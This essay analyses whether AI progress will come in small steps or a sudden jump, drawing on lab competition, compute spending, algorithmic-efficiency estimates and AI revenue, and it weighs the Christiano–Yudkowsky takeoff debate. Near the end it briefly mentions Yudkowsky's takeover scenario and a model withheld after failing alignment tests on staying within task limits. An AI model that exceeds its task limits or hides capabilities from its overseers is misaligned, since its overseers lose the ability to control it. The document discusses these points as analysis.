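| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 months |

The table understates the position of any company that was about to release a better model. Even so, the closest competition was between two companies, and remained so over the summer. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, a gap equivalent to about seven weeks of progress.

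Five or even ten months is short compared with the time a large gain might take to develop. A company six months behind can capture part of a gain that needs three years of work, so the competition argument doesn't require rivals to be equally advanced. The argument is weaker for a gain that one company could develop in three months.

Open models, which anybody can download and run, are also fairly close. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and about four months behind in May 2026. The gap in May was 8 points. The best score normally takes almost seven months to rise that much, but it was rising unusually fast at the time.

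How far open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, an open model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. On Epoch AI's index, a closed model had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months earlier. Epoch also puts the best open model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Chinese developers, who make most of the strongest open models, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch found that the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

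Benchmarks may not show how useful a model is, but open models seem to have become more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

All of these measures cover models that outsiders can test, so they miss any lead that a developer is keeping secret.

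### Who has the compute and the researchers

Few companies can afford to compete at this level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind could easily have been using more than OpenAI. But no company had so much of the compute that the others couldn't repeat its experiments.

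Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. A newcomer can do the same, though its supplier may also be a competitor, as Google and SpaceX are for Anthropic. Most AI compute is used outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic may increase their share quickly.

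Researchers are concentrated too. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for the cost of living. It also credits OpenAI and Google with many of the most notable recent advances, including reasoning models.

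Knowledge spreads between companies when researchers change jobs and when companies work out one another's methods from public information. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months. The competition argument predicts this rapid spread, which helps explain why the leaders stay so close but also makes them more alike. If every company hires from the others and copies whatever works, successful methods will spread quickly, but few people may be working on anything else.

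The leading developers' models differ mostly in emphasis. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models have been better at programming than their overall scores suggest and worse at mathematics, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite pattern. These differences matter to customers but are weak evidence of whether the companies would notice a better paradigm.

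### Why rivals make the same bet

Companies can choose the same approach without any of them being careless. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), the economist Abhijit Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A is slightly more likely to be better, but 99 people then get private information favoring B, and one gets information favoring A. Suppose the person whose information favors A chooses first and picks A. The second person infers that the first had information favoring A, which cancels out her own, so she follows the initial opinion and also picks A. The third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way, as does everyone after him, so all 100 people end up at A.

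Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the same process that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose AI developers choose one after another between two approaches that at first seem equally promising. Each developer has run private tests that identify the better approach two-thirds of the time. It sees earlier developers' choices but not their test results, and it follows its own tests when the evidence is otherwise balanced.

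Once one approach is two choices ahead, the next developer will follow the crowd whatever its own tests show, because two results outweigh one. So will everybody after it. With many developers, the chance that they all settle on the worse approach is

(1/3)² ÷ [(1/3)² + (2/3)²] = 20%

and adding more developers doesn't reduce it. If fifty developers pooled their test results instead, the majority would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

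AI developers know much more about one another than the model assumes. They can use their rivals' models, read their papers and compare benchmark scores, so the popularity of today's paradigm is based on many public successes. The model better fits decisions about whether to test an alternative that has never had much funding. A developer may take its rivals' lack of interest as evidence that they tried the idea and failed, when none of them has tried it and each is making the same inference about the others.

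Cascades also break easily. Fifty developers may have made the same choice based on only two developers' tests, so a couple of convincing public results can lead everyone to rely on their own judgment again. Many companies might therefore adopt an approach at nearly the same time, after a long period when nobody tried it.

Hardware can have the same effect even if no company pays attention to the others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. After graphics cards helped neural networks succeed, designers specialized chips for the calculations those networks need, which makes it more expensive to try ideas that need different calculations. One of her examples is capsule networks, an alternative way to process images that runs poorly on current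 chips.

Suppose a new approach needs only a fifth as many calculations to train as today's models, but existing chips run its calculations at 5% of their normal speed. It then takes 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4 times as long to train. Every developer that tests it on existing chips will reject it, even if their tests are careful and independent. Yet on a chip that ran its calculations at normal speed, it would train five times as fast as today's models.

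Some evidence suggests that AI research has become narrower. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos classified AI preprints by topic and found that the variety of topics had recently stopped growing. Papers from companies were less varied and more influential than those from universities, and company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute. The study predates ChatGPT, whose success probably strengthened this tendency. But researchers should move toward a method that works, so narrower research isn't in itself proof of a mistake.

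Large companies have another reason for caution. As Epoch notes, an unusual idea that ruins a training run costs much more when the run is very large. This explains their choices for the final model better than their choices about what to test beforehand. Epoch estimates that a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI could therefore test an alternative at that scale with less than 3% of the compute it had at the end of 2025. If it doesn't, its researchers probably expect to learn more by using the chips for something else.

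### The chance that nobody tries an alternative

Suppose each of five developers has a 90% chance of skipping a particular alternative approach. If they decide independently, the chance that all five skip it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With fifty independent developers, the chance that all of them skip it falls to 0.5%. But if four of the five developers copy the fifth, the chance that all five skip it is 90%.

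Shared hardware falls between independence and copying. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current chips make the approach look hopeless to every developer, in which case they all skip it. Otherwise, each developer decides independently and has an 80% chance of skipping it. Each developer's overall chance of skipping it is still 90%.

| How developers decide | Chance that none of 5 tries it | Chance that none of 50 tries it |
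|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 0.5% |
| Independently, with a shared obstacle | 66% | 50% |
| By copying one developer | 90% | 90% |

When there is a shared obstacle, extra developers help only until the obstacle is the main reason the approach goes untried.

More time can have the same effect as more developers. If the five independent developers reconsider the question afresh every year, the chance that nobody has tried the approach after five years is 0.9²⁵, or 7%. But companies don't usually start from nothing each year. If one developer rushes a small-scale test and it fails, others may skip the approach for years because they believe the question is settled.

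These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why the frequent changes of lead on Epoch's index are weak evidence about untried approaches. Two companies can overtake each other every few weeks while using the same paradigm. Models of AI races such as Fudenberg and Koh's have the same problem, because their two companies advance along a single scale of capability and so can't differ in what they try.

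### Money for other approaches

Several well-funded new companies are betting against the consensus. Yann LeCun, whose neural networks once read checks for banks, left Meta at the end of 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He thinks language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence because they learn to predict text. His company is working on "world models", which learn from video and other data how the physical world behaves. They predict an abstract description of what will happen rather than every pixel of the next image, which lets them leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

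Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later led research at OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It raised $1 billion that year and $2 billion more in 2025. The company has disclosed very little about its method. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that the period when companies could rely mainly on making models larger was ending, and that they needed new ideas. He was especially interested in why people apply what they learn to new situations so much better than AI models do.

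David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company reportedly raised about $1.1 billion in 2026. Silver wants AI to learn mostly from its own experience through reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero did, instead of starting with human writing. This resembles part of what Byrnes expects from a brain-like system. AlphaZero had a great advantage, though, because the rules of Go are simple and always determine who has won.

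Together these companies raised about $4 billion in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $4 billion a month. The gap shows how strongly the industry favors its current paradigm, but a new approach doesn't need equal funding to get a fair first test. At $2 an hour per chip, half a billion dollars would rent about 28,500 H100s for a year. By Epoch's estimate, that is roughly enough for one GPT-4-scale training run at a time.

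A few independent companies can matter more than many similar ones. If five established developers copy one another, the chance that they all skip an alternative remains 90%. If three newcomers join them, each with an independent 30% chance of trying it, the chance that nobody does falls to 0.9 × 0.7³, or 31%. The 30% figure is too high for most alternatives, though, because each founder has chosen a particular approach. An idea without a famous scientist behind it may be no more likely to get funding than before.

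Investors also seem to have relied heavily on the founders' reputations, since none of the three companies had a product to judge. Relying on reputation is better than funding only what has already worked, but it favors people who succeeded with earlier forms of neural networks. All three companies depend on deep learning, so they add less variety than you might expect from their disagreements with OpenAI.

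The established developers also make some unusual bets. In May 2025 Google showed an experimental model that writes by gradually refining a whole passage, much as image generators do, instead of producing one word after another. Universities test ideas that are cheap to try on a small scale. In 2023 Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton published Mamba, an alternative to part of the transformer. Mamba needs less computation for long texts because the amount grows in proportion to their length, whereas the transformer's main operation compares every word with every other. Companies including Nvidia soon combined the two designs in their own models. Competition worked well in that case, but Mamba had the advantages of suiting existing chips and being useful even in small models.

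An approach that shows its value only in a very large model would be much harder for a university to test. A new company with a billion dollars might be able to test it, probably at a smaller scale than an established developer that discovered it later would. Progress could still jump, because established developers have roughly 20 to 60 times as many chips as the newcomer could rent in the example above. If the approach runs well on those chips, they could apply the extra compute as soon as they believed the newcomer's results.

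## What AI investment since 2022 implies about remaining easy gains

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In 2026 they plan to spend almost five times as much, mostly on data centers for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports more than $210 billion of spending between July and September alone, or 84% of what the companies spent in all of 2024.

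| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | An expensive training run | Employees at one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $150 billion | GPT-4, over $100 million | OpenAI, 375 |
| 2023 | $150 billion | Gemini Ultra, $190 million | OpenAI, 770 |
| 2024 | $250 billion | GPT-4.5, $400 million | OpenAI, 1,700 |
| 2025 | $410 billion | Grok 4, $490 million | Anthropic, 2,000 |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (planned) | Not disclosed | Anthropic, over 5,000 |

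All of these figures are approximate. The training costs aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the figure for GPT-4, while outside researchers estimated the others. Developers rarely say how many researchers they have, so the last column counts all employees. The Anthropic numbers follow from its revenue per employee, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives as $6.6 million for the latest 12 months and $1.4 million for the year before.

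People draw two arguments for continuous progress from spending like this. The first is that more researchers running more experiments should find the easy gains sooner and leave fewer behind. The second is that a sudden jump in scale is harder to fund when training runs are already expensive. If a developer's largest run costs $5 million, one a hundred times as large costs $500 million, which a rich company could find quickly. If its largest run already costs $1 billion, the same increase costs $100 billion. The second argument would hold even if developers had learned nothing from the spending so far.

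### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested whether research uses up easy gains. For each technology, they divided the yearly rate of improvement by the number of researchers, estimated from research spending and wages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so growth per researcher had fallen about 41-fold. They found similar declines in farming and medicine.

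This supports the search argument, and chips are an especially good example because their progress was so smooth. But a fall in progress per researcher doesn't show that the remaining steps are small. In a fixed Pareto pool, records become rarer but the average improvement stays as large. Research in such a field would get harder every year, but researchers would still occasionally make a very large discovery.

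A similar calculation for AI is very rough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, while the share going to research and development (R&D, which includes training) fell. If OpenAI's R&D compute grew tenfold in that time and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then efficiency improved ninefold, or slightly more than three doublings, and each doubling required about twice as much research compute as the one before. For chips, Bloom's figures imply that each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before.

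If this is right, AI developers are using up easy gains much faster than chipmakers did. But research also depends on staff, and staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute. Rivals may also be repeating one another's work. Bloom's measure would then show ideas getting much harder to find, even if plenty of easy gains remained in areas nobody was exploring.

### How fast algorithms are improving

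If easy gains were running out, algorithmic efficiency should eventually improve more slowly, but estimates of how fast it improves vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from different years by how well they predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, based on benchmark scores, was about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Also in 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute that later developers need to match an existing model.

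Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. The estimates imply very different costs for matching it later.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | $33 million | $11 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

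If costs fell sixtyfold a year, somebody could match a broadly capable $100 million model for about $28,000 two years later. That is hard to believe, so such a rate probably can't last long, if it ever held.

Part of the disagreement reflects uncertainty in the estimates. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the halving time, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.6-fold to 256-fold. Every other estimate in the table falls within that range.

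The estimates also measure different things. A model's ability to predict text comes mainly from its initial training, whereas benchmark scores also reflect later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason. Catch-up estimates also include the benefits of copying. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), followers learn from publications and rumors, study how leading models behave, and train on text that those models produce. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this last purpose. Fast catch-up is therefore good evidence that rivals can erase a lead, but much weaker evidence of how many gains remain for the leader to discover.

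*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds another reason for the differences: how much an algorithm helps depends on how much compute people use with it. The threefold yearly rate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain over ten years. But for a training run of 10¹⁶ calculations, about an hour's work for the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet, the paper estimates that the gain over the decade could be only 20-fold. Hardware improved more than that, by 32-fold, if it doubled every two years.

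Most of the gain in large models comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs, the leading language models before transformers, are neural networks that read a text one word at a time. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch accounts for 72% of the measured improvement on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, the switch would account for about 760-fold. This fits poorly with Hanson's view that progress is the sum of many small innovations.

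The transformer's 760-fold advantage built up over several years after Google published the design in 2017. Researchers initially trained much smaller models, for which the advantage was also much smaller, and it grew as developers bought more compute. The gains from a similar invention today might arrive faster, because developers already have the computers that they spent years assembling for transformers.

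Most of the remaining improvement came from balancing the size of a model against the amount of text used to train it. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended making models much larger as compute increased, while adding training text more slowly. Other developers scaled their models in much the same way. In March 2022, after training more than 400 models, DeepMind reported that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Its model Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of its predecessor, Gopher, and performed better with about the same training compute. For two years, several well-funded laboratories had missed a large gain that required no new invention to find. More companies can afford such tests now, so a similar mistake would probably be found sooner.

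Developers were still finding large gains after years of rising investment, so the easy ones can't have been nearly exhausted when the boom began. The estimates show no clear slowdown since then, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. Progress might also have slowed if spending hadn't kept multiplying. Some of the gains probably became available only during the boom, because a technique that helps only large models isn't worth much until somebody can afford to train one. In that case, developers could use up opportunities quickly and still have many left, since each generation of computers would create more.

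### How much of the money pays for search

Most of the capital spending doesn't fund research into new methods. Amazon's spending includes warehouses, and the cloud companies rent much of their AI capacity to customers. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about half of what it used that year served its own customers. Epoch AI projected OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2025 at about $9 billion, which equals about 2% of the four technology companies' capital spending. The comparison is loose because the equipment those companies bought will last for several years.

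Inside the developers, exploration gets far more than the final training runs that produce released models. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% went to final runs. The figure was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. (Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the experiments' share of the actual calculations is probably lower than their share of the spending.)

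Anthropic seems to put an even larger share of its compute into R&D than OpenAI does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. At least 66%, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as in the first half of 2025. Internal use includes staff running Claude for their own work, so some of this money paid for routine programming rather than experiments.

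The objection that the money buys compute for known methods is therefore too strong if it means that developers hardly experiment, but much more plausible if it means that they mostly test variations on the current paradigm. No developer publishes how much it spends on approaches outside that paradigm. For Anthropic, 1% of its $5.93 billion would be $59 million, enough for almost 600 tests at $100,000 each. If one neglected approach in 200 is valuable, as in the earlier example, those tests would find about three. If a frontier developer doesn't try cheap alternatives, the reason can't be lack of money, but it could be a shared belief among developers that they won't work.

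Spending by companies behind the frontier may add little to the search for easy gains. Denain and Wu point out that these companies can skip experiments the leaders have already paid for, so final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Without its video models, MiniMax's share might be as low as 12%, so a sample of three companies is very weak evidence of a general pattern. The two Chinese companies also together spent only about $360 million on R&D compute, each over about a year, so their choices hardly affect the total.

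### Room for a sudden rise in spending

Anthropic has increased its compute spending almost a hundredfold, but this took about three years. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The quarterly figure is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 total. Another 90-fold increase would bring annual spending to more than $3.5 trillion, or about 3% of the world's output.

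AI spending hasn't made the kind of abrupt leap that Christiano said would move him toward Yudkowsky's view. The four technology companies' capital spending hasn't doubled in any year since 2022. The developers' budgets have grown faster but fairly steadily, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

This rapid growth also makes any spending jump smaller when measured in years of growth. If a budget has been doubling every two years, a hundredfold increase equals about 13 years of growth. If it has been tripling every year, the same increase equals about four. A sudden $100 billion training run would therefore be a smaller jump today than you would expect from its price, and much harder to pay for.

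Paying for it would be difficult even for the richest companies. Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which takes these figures from the Financial Times, adds that the market value of the big technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after their quarterly reports. Bank of America still expects their capital spending to rise to as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be a large increase on 2026 but less than a doubling.

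Developers also have to order compute long before they use it. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, of which only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites a Moody's estimate that the five largest data-center operators have $2.8 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments. A company would struggle to suddenly add a $100 billion training run to these plans, and rivals would probably hear about it from suppliers. A government might manage it in an emergency, since the cost would be about four times that of the Manhattan Project.

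A developer's largest training run is often much smaller than it could afford, so it can make one run much larger without raising money, by taking compute from its other work. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 would have paid for about 12 runs the size of GPT-4.5's. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI was spending more on R&D overall. Epoch AI attributes this partly to market pressure, because a larger run would have taken longer. If runs normally grow fourfold a year, a developer that put all its R&D compute into one run would gain less than two years of progress and have to give up its experiments.

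An approach that has had hardly any funding is still at the stage of the $5 million training run. A hundredfold increase would cost $500 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in less than five days, so such a developer could run it on its existing compute if its chips suited the new method. Although the investment since 2022 has left little room to scale up today's models suddenly, it has made it much easier to scale up an approach that rivals have neglected.

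## Whether selling intermediate products keeps steps small

Customers now pay for much of the research that investors used to fund. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion covered about 97% of its operating costs, based on the $567 million operating loss reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but most of that came from accounting adjustments. A developer that can sell each intermediate model has little reason to wait and take one large step.

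Suppose AI that can do all of a company's bookkeeping takes five years of research at $1 billion a year, and would then earn $10 billion a year. If the developer can sell each year's version, and each does another fifth of the work, the first version earns $2 billion a year, twice the cost of the next year's research. Rivals see that AI bookkeeping is profitable and build their own versions, and annual revenue rises by $2 billion at a time. Now suppose nobody trusts the software with any accounts until it can handle all of them. The developer has to spend $5 billion before it earns anything, there are no early sales to attract rivals, and the product reaches the market in one step.

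Sales fund the next model, give developers a reason to build partial abilities, and let rivals see what works. Losing the funding wouldn't cause a jump by itself, since progress would probably just slow down. If rivals couldn't see what worked, one developer might pull ahead while still improving in small steps. For a jump to happen, partial abilities must go unsold, either because customers don't want them or because the developer can't or won't sell them, and someone must pay for the research in the meantime.

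It is now easier to fund a large step without selling intermediate products. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, enough to cover almost two years of costs at the third-quarter rate with no customers. Investors presumably gave it so much because its products were selling, but it could now spend the money on something that wouldn't sell for years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, describes a version of the funding loop that doesn't need customers, in which AI looks exciting in rigged demonstrations, investors pay for larger training runs, and progress speeds up.

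Programming is a good example of a partial ability that earns money. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex in 2021, Yudkowsky thought it had appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it still wasn't useful, and expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". He thought a technology jumps if people build the first version only after it would already be a very big deal, and that people had built Codex somewhat earlier than that. Later events roughly match his prediction. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) attributes OpenAI's growth partly to demand for coding software. Anthropic sells competing tools, and OpenAI has cut some of its prices.

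### Christiano's revenue test

Christiano later suggested using revenue to judge between the two views of takeoff. His comment in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, seems to date from 2023, because it forecasts that year's revenue. He asked how large AI's economic impact would be before AI could double world output every year. People who expect a slow takeoff, in his sense, predict tens of trillions of dollars of annual revenue before that point. He was unsure exactly what the fast-takeoff view predicts, "but let's say somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion". The low end represents something like ten people in a basement, and the high end is just short of the slow-takeoff prediction.

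That range covers six factors of ten. If annual revenue is *R*, the share of the range that AI has passed without a takeoff is

log₁₀(*R* ÷ $10 million) ÷ 6

which is one-third at $1 billion and two-thirds at $100 billion. Somebody who spread their prediction evenly over the six factors would have given revenue only a one-third chance of reaching $100 billion before a takeoff. On the slow-takeoff view it was almost certain to. The evidence therefore favors a slow takeoff by about three to one, and somebody who started with a 75% probability of a fast takeoff should now be at 50%.

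Christiano guessed that "general and giant deep learning systems" would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion over the next two or three years, if not sooner. The first guess was about right. OpenAI's annualized revenue was between $1.5 billion and $2 billion by the end of 2023, so it probably earned around $1 billion that year. Anthropic added less than $100 million, judging by the $5.0 billion total for 2023 to 2025 in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The Greek news site Liberal.gr reported that OpenAI alone reached a rate of $10 billion a year in June 2025. That was near the early end of Christiano's range. Near the late end, in early 2026, the two companies together were earning at a rate of about $44 billion a year.

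### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI hasn't published its accounts. Its revenue figures are annualized, meaning they project a year's revenue from a shorter period, and they often come from unnamed sources. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from its stock-market filing. The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for December and February.

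| Period | OpenAI, annualized revenue | Anthropic, revenue scaled up to a year |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $10 billion (June) | $2.3 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $21.4 billion (December) | $8.2 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $25 billion (February) | $18.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | $46.2 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion (September) | $67.8 billion |

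OpenAI's September figure is the least certain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated an estimate of almost $70 billion from unnamed sources. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explained that investors had reached this number by applying 70% growth to a starting figure of $40 billion, using Anthropic's way of counting. OpenAI counts differently, and its revenue was roughly $50 billion. If revenue grew 70% during the quarter to reach $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the start, so the August reports of more than $40 billion may also have been too high.

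Anthropic's own announcements match its revenue more closely. Fortune (2026) reported an annualized rate of $47 billion in May, close to the company's annualized second-quarter revenue of $46.2 billion.

The dispute about OpenAI hardly affects Christiano's test. If OpenAI earns $50 billion a year, the two companies together earn about $118 billion, which is 68% of the way through his range. If it earns $70 billion, they are 69% of the way through. Doubling the total to allow for Google, Microsoft and everyone else would add only five percentage points. The two companies actually received probably a little over $60 billion in the past 12 months, and using that figure instead gives about 63%.

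The choice of range matters more. Christiano said he would accept an upper end of $100 trillion, which reduces the share of the range that AI has passed to 58%. Byrnes, replying in the same thread, thought the low end had never been plausible. He thought everyone should have expected AI to earn at least $1 billion, because the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s. If the range runs from $1 billion to $10 trillion, AI has passed 52% of it, and the evidence favors a slow takeoff by only two to one.

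### Whether early profits affect a later leap

Byrnes also objected to attributing any revenue prediction to the fast-takeoff view. He doesn't regard language models as an early form of AGI, so he can't predict their earnings from his beliefs about AGI, just as a physicist can't work out how quickly tritium decays from the law of conservation of energy. Christiano answered that if ordinary AI transforms the world first, the takeoff is slow by definition. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore think ordinary AI will stop short of transforming the world, and he asked why it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

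Christiano is right that there must be some limit, but Byrnes can put it near the top of the range without contradicting himself. Byrnes expected language models mainly to assist skilled people, with an impact perhaps comparable to the internet's, and revenue of $118 billion is almost no evidence against that view.

Another reader accepted Christiano's estimate of the evidence but thought it too weak to change a confident person's mind. Christiano replied that ten factors of two would take somebody from 99.9% confidence to 50%, so people can't keep ignoring a couple of them every few years.

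Yudkowsky objects that profits from one kind of AI may have nothing to do with progress in another. Christiano had claimed that someone could have profited from a half-price version six months earlier. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a company that sells a superhuman translator for those six months. It makes a lot of money, and then a far more powerful system arrives and everyone dies anyway. In the bookkeeping example, a developer might sell excellent accounting software for years and use the revenue to fund research on a different kind of AI that was useless until finished, so the sales would not make the leap any smaller.

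However, Yudkowsky did say what sort of revenue would surprise him. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI before a takeoff, and probably trillions in revenue too. Yudkowsky called this picture "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue is still below $125 billion, but it roughly quadrupled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Even if it now takes a full year to quadruple, it would reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half. That would be stronger evidence against Yudkowsky than passing $100 billion, because he himself said that revenue on this scale would surprise him.

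Before a takeoff, Christiano's test can also only produce evidence against a fast one, since revenue growth without a takeoff always counts against it. He accepts this as unavoidable, because the view that the world could end at any moment before a certain date becomes less likely every day the world doesn't end. But the same evidence also favors people who expect no takeoff at all. And the test concerns how big the AI industry gets before a takeoff, not how large the steps in AI ability are. AI revenue could reach $10 trillion and ability could still jump afterwards.

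### Revenue and ability

Revenue depends on how much people use AI and what they pay for it, as well as on what it can do. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), so it grew about twelvefold in a year. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose at about its usual pace over the same period. Anthropic's growth then fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, without a comparable slowdown in how fast its models improved.

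Much of the growth came from existing customers. Financial Express reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Better models presumably made some of the new uses possible. A model that can finish a programming job without help is worth far more than one that nearly can, even if their test scores are close.

Revenue could also grow smoothly while ability jumped, so steady revenue growth is weak evidence of steady technical progress. A developer with no spare chips can't serve many more customers, however good its new model is, and large companies take months to change how they work.

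### When developers hold back a model

Developers earn sales revenue from an ability only if they are willing to offer it to customers. Yudkowsky expected the owners of a very powerful AI to keep quiet about abilities that would alarm people but weren't yet enough to save the world, because revealing them would attract unwelcome attention.

OpenAI had a more ordinary reason for stopping the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. PYMNTS quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, on the trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle.

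While OpenAI withholds the model, customers can't pay for its improvements, rivals can't test it or learn from it, and revenue from older products has to fund its successor. But the delay probably won't cause a large jump. If OpenAI's next release comes six months late and includes all the progress made in the meantime, customers will get half a year of progress at once, which is about seven points on Epoch's index at the recent rate. A delay can produce a jump worth many years of progress only if it lasts for years or if the developer improves much faster in private than the field did before.

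Close rivals normally keep such delays short, but not if all the leading developers hold back together, perhaps because regulators won't let them sell their strongest models. Customers could get several years of improvement at once when those models are released.

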